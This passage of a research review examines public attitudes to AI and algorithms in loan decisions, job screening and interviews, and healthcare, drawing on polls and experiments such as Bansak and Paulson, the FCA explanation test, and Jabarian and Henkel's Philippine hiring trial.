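| Data that may link to gender | 62p | 44p |
| Data that may link to ethnicity | 63p | 46p |
| Social media data | 76p | 49p |

The Behavioural Insights Team concluded that people have a negative perception of algorithmic lending, but the neutral group's choices are weak evidence for that. Moving 75p to Bank A would have given both bankers the same pay, so spectators who simply disliked unequal pay had a reason to do it. Only 17.5% moved more than 75p, leaving Bank B's banker worse off than Bank A's, while 28.5% moved money to Bank B. On average, spectators who assumed greater accuracy imposed no penalty.

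The other descriptions had a clearer effect. The share of spectators who left Bank B's banker worse off rose to 33%, and most of the average penalty remained when spectators assumed the bank was more accurate. Still, 76p only evened out the bankers' pay. In another hypothetical decision, spectators in the neutral group moved 155p away from a bank that paid no UK corporation tax.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the data, because each of these descriptions also warned of unequal lending. It also does not show which data people dislike most. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body that worked on the experiment, writes in *Public attitudes on the fair use of data and algorithms in finance* (2020) that people are less concerned about social media data than about data related to sex and ethnicity. The amounts suggest the opposite, and the differences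 between the three were not statistically significant.

People seem less opposed to the algorithm itself when they can see how well it performs. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, ran a conjoint experiment in which 4,240 Americans chose between decision-makers for bank loans. Each profile showed the default rate among borrowers and the shares of low-risk white and minority applicants the decision-maker wrongly refused. With performance equal on average, people chose a human manager over an algorithm by 4.3 percentage points. Lowering the default rate by one point raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by the same 4.3 points.

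Opinion was more divided than that small margin suggests. In the same study, 38% thought that real-world algorithms are both fairer than managers and better at limiting defaults, while 30% thought managers are better on both counts. Each group tended to choose the decision-maker it rated higher. The sample was opt-in and dates from mid-2022, before ChatGPT, so the shares may not hold for Americans today.

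Bansak and Paulson also found a gap between what people say about fairness and how they choose. When asked directly, 24% of respondents said their top priority was for racial groups to be wrongly refused at equal rates. But when respondents chose between algorithms, narrowing the difference in these rates by one percentage point raised an algorithm's chance of being chosen by only 0.8 points. Wrongly refusing one percentage point fewer of the low-risk minority applicants raised it by 3.6 points. Respondents had to work out the difference between groups themselves, which may have weakened its effect, although people who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight. Respondents also had no loan of their own at stake.

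None of these studies tested the effect of the label directly by describing the same credit model to some people as a credit score and to others as AI. Consumer Reports came closest when it asked people what they would want to know if AI refused them a loan, and what they would want to know if people did. The most common answer to both questions was a list of all the factors and their weight, at 63% for AI and 61% for people. But every respondent answered both questions, so many may have given similar answers to be consistent.

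### Approval and refusal

Applicants' reactions depend on the outcome as well as on who decides. In *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies on how consumers react when an algorithm or a human accepts or rejects their applications, including for loans. People reacted less positively to an approval by an algorithm than by a human. The difference was smaller for rejections. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, where two of the researchers worked, these reactions contradicted what managers expected.

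Yalcin and colleagues explain people's less positive reaction to approvals by algorithms by how they assign credit and blame. Applicants can easily take a loan officer's approval as a sign of personal merit, but this is harder when software approves them. After a refusal, people protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms?*, co-author Stefano Puntoni says that they do this "no matter who or what made the decision". If this explanation is right, a bank that automates its approvals loses some goodwill among the customers it wants to keep. But those customers may still react positively, and they would not necessarily turn the loan down.

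*For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) found in six experiments with 2,794 participants that people thought an unfavourable decision fairer from AI than from a person, largely because they saw AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased weakened the effect. The experiments used workplace decisions, for example about a conflict between employees, where people may suspect a manager of personal dislike. Loan applicants have less reason to suspect this of an officer who has never met them, so the result may not apply to credit.

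In *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?*, Xu and Qi found that customers generally preferred human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers were more accepting of the algorithm when they found its decision process easier to understand.

### What happens when lenders explain more

A test by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, found that understanding a decision was different from being able to find its mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults from an online panel five credit decisions that a lender had made with the help of an algorithm. Participants imagined themselves as each applicant and either accepted or challenged the decision, earning money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals.

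The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. The third combined elements of both, and the fullest added the exact decision rule.

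People who saw the simple list judged 82% of the decisions correctly, seven percentage points more than people who saw the fullest explanation. Nearly everyone noticed when the algorithm had relied on a debt collection account that the applicant did not have, whichever explanation they saw. Fewer people caught faulty reasoning. One applicant earned £180,000 a year, but the algorithm refused the application solely because of debt collection accounts. Of those who saw the simple list, 77% challenged this refusal, compared with 59% of those who saw the exact rule. When the algorithm ignored another applicant's income of £280,000, 51% of those with the simple list challenged the decision, compared with 31% of those with the exact rule.

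Even so, 78% of those who also saw the rule thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the simple list, and those who saw the rule were slightly more confident about challenging a wrong decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. Their experiment was not designed to test that idea. It also had no group without an explanation, so it does not show that lenders should explain nothing. The "errors" in reasoning were refusals that departed from the researchers' own simplified predictions, and a real lender might defend some of them.

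Still, borrowers given the kind of explanation they ask for may not challenge a refusal that rests on faulty reasoning. Most Americans told Consumer Reports they wanted a list of factors and weights, which closely resembles the second kind of explanation. With that kind, only 71% of people challenged one of the two faulty refusals, and only 40% challenged the other.

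## What do people think of AI that screens and interviews job applicants?

Job applicants may have to spend half an hour talking to an AI, so researchers can observe how they react as well as ask people for their opinions. The results seem to conflict. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with AI judging a job interview. But when a recruitment firm in the Philippines let applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI, 78% chose the AI.

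### American attitudes in 2023 and 2024

Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* reports a May 2024 survey in which NORC asked 2,022 US adults how they felt about AI in decisions on loans, tenancies, medical treatment and jobs. According to the digital rights group EFF, 72% were uncomfortable with AI grading a job interview, including 45% who were very uncomfortable. No other use in the survey made so many people very uncomfortable.

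Respondents also imagined that a program had decided whether they would get an interview. In that case, 83% would want to know what information about them the program had used, and 91% would want the chance to correct any mistakes in that information. Applicants lose nothing by correcting a mistake, so the 91% doesn't measure how many people reject such programs altogether.

Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) found that opinion depends on the stage of hiring at which AI is used. Most Americans (71%) opposed letting AI make the final decision, and only 7% were in favour. When AI reviewed applications, 41% were opposed, 28% in favour and 30% not sure. Still, 66% said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

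Of the people who would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI in hiring, 44% wrote that AI would miss the human side of an applicant or that they preferred dealing with a person, and only 3% mentioned bias or discrimination. Among Americans overall, 47% thought AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants in the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. But 44% expected AI to be worse at seeing potential in somebody who doesn't quite fit the job description, and 17% expected it to be better. Opinions of the personal finance score in 2018 were almost the reverse, with more Americans considering it effective than fair.

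In a Pew Research Center survey, 61% of respondents had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring. Of these, 71% would not want to apply to an employer that did so, compared with 52% of those who had heard a lot. Familiarity may make people less wary, but respondents with more education were also more likely to have heard of these systems, so the survey can't show that learning about them changes anyone's mind.

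### Sorting, grading, interviewing and deciding

People rate AI in hiring differently depending on the task it does. The table lists the polls whose questions each covered one task, with the pollster or publisher in the last column.

| What the AI does | Result | Country and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews applications | 41% oppose, 28% favour | US, published 2023 | Pew Research Center |
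| Grades a video interview | 72% uncomfortable | US, May 2024 | Consumer Reports |
| Conducts the interview | 43% uncomfortable, 32% comfortable | US, October 2024 | Talker Research |
| Makes the final decision | 71% oppose, 7% favour | US, published 2023 | Pew Research Center |

Because the questions differ, only the two Pew results can be strictly compared. They show that people object much less to AI reviewing applications than to AI making hiring decisions. The task also matters, since Americans in 2018 found automated CV screening more acceptable than automated scoring of video interviews.

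One possible reason is that a video gives the software more to judge. Consumer Reports mentions products that assess an applicant's choice of words, facial expressions and apparent enthusiasm. Applicants can choose what to put in a CV but may not know how a frown or a flat voice affects their score. However, the question covered grading a whole interview, so the 72% doesn't show how many people would accept a tool that assessed only what applicants say.

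People were less hostile to AI conducting the interview. Talker Research polled 1,000 Americans for *Newsweek* and found no majority against it, with 26% undecided. Baby boomers were the most uncomfortable, with 56% of them saying so. An AI interviewer can ask the questions and pass the recording to a recruiter to judge, but respondents may not have had that arrangement in mind.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, measured how much job seekers care who makes the hiring decision. In their conjoint experiment, 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. In each system, the AI either decided alone, screened out some applicants before a human chose among the rest, or only made suggestions to a human. The systems also differed in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and in several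 safeguards.

People were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which AI only made suggestions than one in which AI decided alone. They were 25.7 points more likely to choose one in which AI screened applicants before a human decided. The difference is small, even though a screening system can reject people before any human has seen their application. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether a human made the final decision than about whether that human would see their own application. Lowering wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants had about the same effect as involving a human, at 28.5 points.

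### Newer polls from Britain and the United States

British opinion in 2026 was clearly negative, even about using AI to sort applications. In a YouGov poll reported in The Global Recruiter's *Majority think AI job sift is ‘unacceptable’* (2026), 64% called it unacceptable for employers to use AI to narrow down job applications. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* adds that 70% would prefer a face-to-face interview to a video call, so some of the dislike of AI interviews may be a dislike of any interview on a screen. British results are also a poor guide to European opinion, because Ipsos found British people unusually nervous about AI.

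In the United States, polls by Quinnipiac University in 2025 and by Rutgers University found that only about a third of people accept a role for AI in hiring. These polls didn't repeat Pew's 2023 questions, so they can't show a trend.

Polls of job seekers are more relevant than polls of the general public, but they often come from companies in the recruitment business. WTOP's *Job seekers increasingly skeptical of AI looking at their resume* (2025) reports a survey by the staffing firm Express Employment Professionals, in which 62% of respondents would consider not applying to companies that rely too heavily on AI in hiring. People can easily agree with that statement, because it describes the reliance as excessive and commits them only to considering it. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed 2,832 job seekers and found more acceptance. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring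 leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that candidates will accept AI interviews, but only with human review and clear rules.

### A field experiment with 70,000 applications

The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. It randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants, with 40,103 to be interviewed by an AI, 13,557 to be interviewed by a human recruiter, and 13,396 to choose between the two.

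The AI was a voice agent that interviewed applicants by phone. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, applicants learned that they were talking to an AI and that a human would review the interview and make the hiring decision. They then took a language test and an analytical test. In all three groups, a recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

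| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. These figures count everybody in each group, including people who hung up on the AI. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 48% had predicted lower retention after AI interviews and 13% had predicted higher. In the revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

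Offers and retention show that the procedure worked for the firm, but they are only indirect evidence of what applicants thought of it. Recruiters may have made more offers because the AI gave them more information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers.

The 2025 paper also reports closer measures of acceptance. Of the applicants who received an offer, 92.1% accepted it after an AI interview and 93.6% after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. In a survey, the two groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm (8.97 on a ten-point scale with the AI, 8.84 with a human). Applicants found the AI conversation less natural, but fewer of them felt discriminated against because of their gender (3.3% compared with 6.0%). Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and the most annoyed may not have responded.

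Few applicants refused outright. Jabarian and Henkel classified 5% of the AI interviews as ending because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. This is a minimum, because it includes only people who said so during the call.

### Why did 78% choose the AI?

The choice group is the most direct test of acceptance, because these applicants could have a human interviewer just by asking. In this group, 82% of those who applied online and 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre in person chose the AI.

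Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a main reason applicants chose the AI interviewer. The AI could interview them at any time, even as soon as they received the invitation, while a human recruiter had to schedule a time. Applicants in a hurry for work may have chosen the shorter wait and not cared much who asked the questions.

The way the firm offered the choice may also have affected what applicants chose. Recruiters asked those who came in person which interviewer they wanted. The AI called applicants who did not respond to their invitation in time, explained how it worked, and then asked them the same question. These applicants were already talking to the AI, so staying on the line was the easy option. The experiment did not vary this procedure, so its effect is unknown.

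General attitudes to AI made surprisingly little difference to whether applicants for a call centre job chose an AI interviewer. Among survey respondents, 77% of those who expected AI to benefit them at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to harm them.

Applicants who chose the AI scored somewhat lower on a six-point language scale than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 compared with 3.37. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which presents follow-up work by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, treats the choice as strategic, with people picking the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. A weak candidate might hope that an AI would be easier to impress. If so, the 78% figure partly reflects where applicants saw their best chance, and is weaker evidence that they like AI.

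### Applicants who drop out

American field experiments have found far more people giving up, though AI may not have been the reason. In *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a recruitment platform invited applicants for junior technology jobs to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview, and about 75% did not complete it. Two of the researchers work at the platform. The experiment had no comparison group invited to an equally long interview with a human, which many applicants might also have skipped.

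Five months later, 16% of the people who had not completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed it but failed and 23% of those who had passed. Aka and colleagues conclude that completing the interview reflects how seriously people were looking for work. The figures don't suggest that most dropouts left because they had found a better job, though people content to stay in their old job would not have reported a new one.

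Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps:

- Some only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did.
- A small group of 94 received an invitation to a live interview on Zoom, and 68% took part.
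- The rest had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and 40% completed the recording.

About half of the applicants asked for a recording were told that AI would assess it, and the rest were told that the hiring team would. Those who expected AI were only three percentage points less likely to finish. That difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a drop of around seven points. Having to record answers at all put off many more people than being told that AI would assess them.

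In a separate vignette experiment with 606 people in suitable occupations, respondents rated a recorded interview 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and a live one 7.8. They also assumed that the employer had invited more applicants to recorded interviews than to live ones, which made their own chances look worse. An employer who swaps a live interview for a recording assessed by AI could easily blame the AI for a loss of applicants that the recording caused.

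### Do surveys exaggerate, or do applicants have no choice?

The polls conflict with applicants' behaviour partly because they covered different people and different uses of AI. The polls surveyed Americans and Britons, most of whom were not applying for a job, while Jabarian and Henkel observed people in the Philippines who wanted a particular job. Those applicants were also more optimistic about AI, with 47% expecting it to affect them well at work and 19% badly. Humans made every hiring decision in the experiment, so it doesn't show how applicants respond to the most unpopular use, AI making the final decision.

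One possible explanation for any gap that remains is that surveys exaggerate resistance. Respondents lose nothing by turning down an imaginary employer, and those who have never met an AI interviewer may imagine something worse than a polite phone call. Two findings support this explanation: most of the pessimists about AI in the choice group still chose it when a human was available, and the AI assessor had only a small effect in the experiment by Avery and colleagues.

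The other explanation is that applicants put up with AI because they need the job. One young woman who told the Pew Research Center she would apply explained, "It's not like I have much of a choice." In the Philippine experiment, applicants in the AI group who refused the interview stood to lose their chance of a job in an industry that pays comparatively well there. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they approved.

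Wang and colleagues found some evidence of reluctant compliance. On a five-point scale, job seekers rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. But only 7.8% clearly doubted its legitimacy and clearly intended to apply anyway. Most respondents' intentions were in line with their beliefs. The study measured intentions rather than actual applications, and some of the doubters may still apply if they need the money.

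If people stay in the process out of need, those with better alternatives should leave more often. *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports this pattern among people who already have a job. But Avery and colleagues found little sign of it in their experiment. Applicants with at least eight years of relevant experience completed 39% of their recorded interviews, compared with 40% for all applicants. In the vignette experiment, people who expected to get more interviews elsewhere were no less willing to complete a recorded one. Both results combine interviews to be assessed by AI with those to be assessed by a human, so they are an imperfect test of how people respond to AI.

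Most people choose an AI interview when they could have a human interviewer, so a lack of alternatives can't be the only reason people accept AI interviews. On present evidence, surveys probably overstate resistance to AI that asks the questions while a human decides. There is no comparable reason to discount survey responses about AI that rejects applicants by itself.

A better test would ask applicants what they think of AI interviews, then let them choose between an AI and a human interviewer who is available just as quickly. If people who had objected still chose the AI, the surveys would have overstated their resistance. Switching to the human once the wait was equal would mean that they had a real objection but had accepted the AI for convenience. Comparing employed and unemployed applicants within the same experiment would show how much needing a job affects the results.

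Researchers would also have to start with the job advertisement, because everyone in these experiments had already applied, and the experiments therefore missed people who avoid employers that use AI interviews. An employer could mention AI interviews in a random half of its advertisements and count the applications each version attracts. To learn how applicants respond to full automation, it would have to tell some of them truthfully that software would make the decision, and count how many stayed.

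## What do people think of AI in diagnosis, treatment and health insurance?

A doctor and a patient normally want the same thing, a correct diagnosis and a treatment that works, whereas a bank or an employer can gain by turning an applicant away. This may partly explain why software that assesses cancer risk from a scan had the highest net score of the eight uses in the UK survey. But healthcare also includes booking appointments, translating for patients and deciding whether an insurer will pay for a treatment. Like a bank judging a loan application, an insurer judging a claim keeps the money if it refuses. Americans' opinions of these uses range from broad support to heavy opposition, so a single figure for "AI in healthcare" is not very informative.

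### From translation to insurance claims

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center report published in October. Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults from its probability panel between 22 and 28 June 2026. For each of eight tasks, it asked whether people were open to AI doing the work alone, open to it if a human did the final review, or opposed to any use of AI.

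Translation was the most popular task, with 78% of respondents open to AI translating for a patient and 12% wanting it to have no part. The 78% included 52% who wanted a human to review the translation and 26% who would let AI translate on its own. Solid majorities were also open to AI scheduling appointments. About half or more would let it analyse and explain scans and laboratory tests if a human reviewed its work. Support was lower for diagnosis, and very few people wanted AI to diagnose patients on its own.

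People were least accepting of AI in decisions about insurance claims. Almost half (46%) wanted it to have no role, and only 5% would let it decide alone, so most of those open to AI must have wanted human review. Yam and colleagues report that 65% of Asian adults were open to AI having some role in these decisions, compared with 45% of Hispanic adults, 40% of white adults and 39% of Black adults.

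People may object to the insurer as much as to the software. The local news site Fingerlakes1.com, in *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), reports that at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25% for doctors. A patient who has fought an insurer over a bill has a reason to dislike any tool that helps it refuse claims faster. But the question about claims mentioned only AI, so we can't tell how much of the opposition would remain if the insurer's staff did the same work.

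Other polls have found a similar order of tasks. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* asked 1,000 Americans in May 2026 which tasks they would trust only to a human healthcare provider. The most common choice was adjusting their medicines (62.9%), followed by addressing concerns about medicines (57.5%) and emotional support (54.8%). About half (50.9%) chose interpreting their laboratory results or health records, but only 31.8% chose dietary advice.

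The percentages depend heavily on the question. Solid majorities in Pew's survey were open to AI scheduling appointments, while 39.6% were comfortable with it in a Sacred Heart University poll reported in EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key*. In the same poll, 24.7% were comfortable with AI diagnosing health conditions and 12.7% with AI in surgical procedures.

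Diagnosis also covers different uses of AI. In an earlier Pew survey, from December 2022, which IT-Online describes, 65% of Americans would want AI to check them for skin cancer, but 59% would not want a robot to perform parts of their surgery, and 79% would not want a chatbot if they were seeking mental health support. Checking a picture of a mole for cancer is a much narrower task than diagnosing whatever is wrong with a patient, and people may find it easier to imagine software doing it well.

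### Comfort with a doctor who uses AI

Pew also asked how people would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnosis and treatment. Most (60%) said they would be uncomfortable, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% were not sure.

A Gallup poll published two weeks after Pew's report seems to contradict it. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that more than half of Americans are comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions if a clinician can review and override them. Gallup's scenario gives AI a larger role than Pew's, because the AI makes the decisions instead of just aiding the doctor. The promise of an override probably explains much of the difference, though the polls' wording also differed in other ways.

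Findings on the trend also conflict. Vaidya reports that patients are becoming more comfortable with AI making such decisions. But a January 2026 SSRS survey for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center found 42% of Americans open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Both trends could be real if people have become more willing to accept AI under a doctor's control while their general opinion of AI has worsened. Asking the same people both questions over several years would test this, but no poll has yet done so.

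*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey led by Stanford University in which only about a quarter of Americans were comfortable with healthcare providers using AI. Nearly a third were neutral, so fewer than half were uncomfortable. A much larger share, 88.4%, said a healthcare provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan.

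Handler and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health. The political result matches the British survey, in which people on the left and right agreed almost exactly about cancer scans but disagreed about welfare. Education mattered much more, with 46.3% of college graduates favouring doctors using AI to generate second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma.

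### Young adults have become more pessimistic

In Pew's survey, 37% of Americans expected AI in diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, 36% expected it to make their health worse, and 26% expected little difference. The table compares these expectations with how comfortable people are with their own doctor using AI. The comfort figures by age come from Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the Pew report.

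| Group | Comfortable with own doctor using AI | Expect better health outcomes | Expect worse health outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| Under 30 | 23% | 31% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| Lower income | 22% | 25% | 41% |
| Upper income | 43% | 55% | 26% |

The national averages have hardly changed since 2022, but young adults have become more pessimistic and older adults more optimistic. The share of adults under 30 who expected worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of those aged 65 and over who expected better outcomes rose by eight percentage points. In 2022, more young adults were optimistic than pessimistic. Their change of mind may have little to do with medicine, because Pew has also found that young Americans are increasingly wary of AI and worried that it will take jobs.

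The shares of Hispanic and Black adults expecting worse outcomes also rose, by 11 and 12 points respectively. Racial groups differed fairly little in how comfortable they were with their doctor using AI. Among Asian adults (English speakers only), 39% were comfortable, compared with 31% of white, 30% of Black and 24% of Hispanic adults. The gap between men (36%) and women (24%) was larger than most of the racial gaps.

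Opinions differed more by income than by race. Upper-income adults were about twice as likely as lower-income adults to be comfortable with AI and to expect better outcomes from it. They were also more open to AI in all eight tasks, including routine ones such as prescription refills, where 86% of upper-income and 59% of lower-income adults were open to it. A refill isn't a high-stakes decision, so fear of a wrong diagnosis can't fully explain the gap. Poorer people may doubt that they will share in the benefits. Among all respondents, 26% expected AI to make costs worse and 19% expected it to make them better.

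People can also expect AI to help in some ways and do harm in others. Fingerlakes1.com reports that 31% of Pew's respondents expected AI to improve access to care, while 20% expected it to worsen access. But 51% expected it to worsen the privacy of health information, and only 8% expected an improvement. For relationships between patients and their providers, 47% expected damage and 10% expected a benefit. Someone could therefore believe that AI will make diagnoses more accurate and still not want their provider to use it.

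### Most patients want to know, and many don't

In August, Pew published more results from the same June survey. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans said a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% were not sure. Among those who said a provider had used it, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Many of the people who answered Pew's question about comfort were therefore judging something they had never knowingly experienced.

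Most people wanted their doctors to tell them. For 72%, it was extremely or very important that a provider say whether they are using AI. The demand depended on the task:

| Use of AI | Want to be told |
|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 56% |

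People who want to be told when AI is used do not necessarily object to it. According to the Pew Research Center, 86% of white adults and 64% of Black adults wanted to know if AI was used to make a diagnosis, but the two groups were almost equally comfortable with their own doctor using it. More than half of Americans also wanted to know if AI was used in scheduling, though most were willing to accept it.

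Just over half of patients (53%) thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, while 17% thought they had quite a bit or a great deal. Yam and colleagues also found that 63% wanted more say and 21% were comfortable with what they had. White adults (60%) were more likely to feel they had little or no say than Hispanic (40%), Black (43%) or Asian adults (42%). Yam and colleagues did not ask what form a greater say should take, so a patient who wanted more might want to refuse AI altogether or just want the doctor to ask first.

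### People who dislike AI diagnosis also ask chatbots about their symptoms

In a Pew Research Center survey, a quarter of Americans said they use AI chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares use them to understand lab results or learn more about a doctor's diagnosis. Nearly all who get health information from chatbots find it at least somewhat helpful, but they are divided on whether they feel comfortable giving chatbots personal health information.

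People use AI for health information even when they don't strongly trust it. Gallup found that only 4% strongly trust the accuracy of health information from AI. Of those who had used AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days, 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

A quarter of the public asks chatbots about symptoms, which shows that many people find AI useful as a source of advice. They may still not want it to decide about their treatment. A person who consults a chatbot chose to do so and can ignore the answer or take it to a doctor, while a patient whose hospital uses AI may not know about it and can't easily overrule it. Chatbot use therefore doesn't prove that people who object to AI diagnosis in polls accept it in practice.

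People who have used AI for their health have a better opinion of its clinical uses. In the survey by Handler and colleagues, 36.6% of these users trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal" to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of people who had not used it for their health. Handler and colleagues acknowledge that people already comfortable with AI may have been more likely to try it.

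### When people read about one particular cancer test

Two other American surveys suggest that people view a specific medical tool more favourably than AI diagnosis in general. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025) describes both surveys, led by Michael Sobolev of the University of Southern California and Patrycja Sleboda of Baruch College. In the first, only 17% of people said they trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems.

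In the second survey, people read about a system that examines digital images of the cervix for changes that can come before cancer. The description was based on a real technology called automated visual evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave the tool's potential the highest average rating, followed by their excitement about it, their trust in it, their understanding of it and their fear of it.

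Sobolev was surprised by the gap between people's general opinions and their reaction to a real example, and concluded that learning about specific examples can help to build trust. That may be right, but the surveys didn't measure whether trust changed. In the first, people compared AI with a human expert, while in the second they rated a tool with no human alternative mentioned. Somebody could think the cervical test has great potential and still trust a doctor more. A vignette experiment using the same question for AI in general and for the cervical test would show whether the example raises trust.

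The respondents also had little experience of AI by 2026 standards, since only 20.9% had used ChatGPT. However, their favourable reaction fits the high ratings for AI cancer detection in the UK survey and Pew's 2022 survey, so it is unlikely to be unique to this study.

### Do people expect a machine to overlook what is unique about them?

The best-known psychological explanation for resistance to medical AI is *uniqueness neglect*, the concern that AI is less able than a human to account for a person's particular characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed it in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A patient might accept that the software can identify what usually helps people with the same symptoms, but still worry that it will overlook what is unusual about their own case.

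Their first experiments showed this resistance in both real and hypothetical choices. People were less likely to use healthcare if the provider was automated (study 1), and they were willing to pay less for it (study 2). They also responded less to differences in performance when the provider was a machine (studies 3A to 3C), so greater accuracy added less to the appeal of an AI than to that of a doctor. In study 4, people counted automation itself as a drawback when comparing providers.

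Longoni and colleagues used their later experiments to examine why people resisted medical AI. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique (study 5), and the concern that AI would overlook their individual needs statistically accounted for the resistance (study 6). Such a correlation is fairly weak evidence of a cause, because someone who dislikes medical AI for another reason may also agree with that concern. In the last three studies, the researchers therefore changed the situation to see whether the resistance would go away. It did when the care was described as personalised (study 7), when the patient was somebody else (study 8), and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision (study 9).

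Study 8 is especially useful for separating the explanations, because people who avoided AI only because they thought it inaccurate should have wanted to spare other patients as well. Accepting AI for others but not for themselves makes sense if people believe that their own case is special and other people's are more ordinary. But they may also just be less careful when someone else bears the risk. The result of Study 9 also has more than one explanation, because a doctor who makes the decision can catch ordinary errors and take responsibility for them, as well as pay attention to what is unusual about the patient.

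Researchers also disputed how strong the resistance is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) praised the experiments but objected that readers could conclude that people reject medical AI however accurate it is. In the original data, people preferred the human when the two providers had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agreed in their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, that resistance is one consideration among several, including cost and performance, and wrote that "people do not always reject healthcare provided by AI". Polls seldom say how accurate the AI is, so some of the 60% who told Pew they would be uncomfortable might well choose an AI they knew to be better than their doctor.

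Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge offer another explanation in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. Based on five experiments with 2,699 participants, they argue that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. Patients can't observe a doctor's reasoning directly either, but it feels familiar. This explanation is compatible with the uniqueness account, and two of the three researchers behind that account also worked on this one.

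### How well uniqueness explains the newer surveys

Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the idea of uniqueness neglect. Americans are much more open to AI that a human reviews, as we would expect from study 9. But they also want a human to review translations, where mistakes presumably matter more than the patient's uniqueness. The Angus Reid Forum, a polling organisation, also found that some people explain their views by saying that healthcare should be based on the individual and not on algorithms, though the people who did not use AI gave lack of trust and fear of harm as their main reasons.

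In the cervical cancer survey, men trusted AI in healthcare more than women did and feared it less. Most of the men who rated the test were judging something that only other people would undergo, and the results of Study 8 suggest that they would respond favourably, which may partly explain the difference. But men were also more comfortable than women in Pew's survey, which asked about their own diagnosis and treatment, so the gap between the sexes needs another explanation as well.

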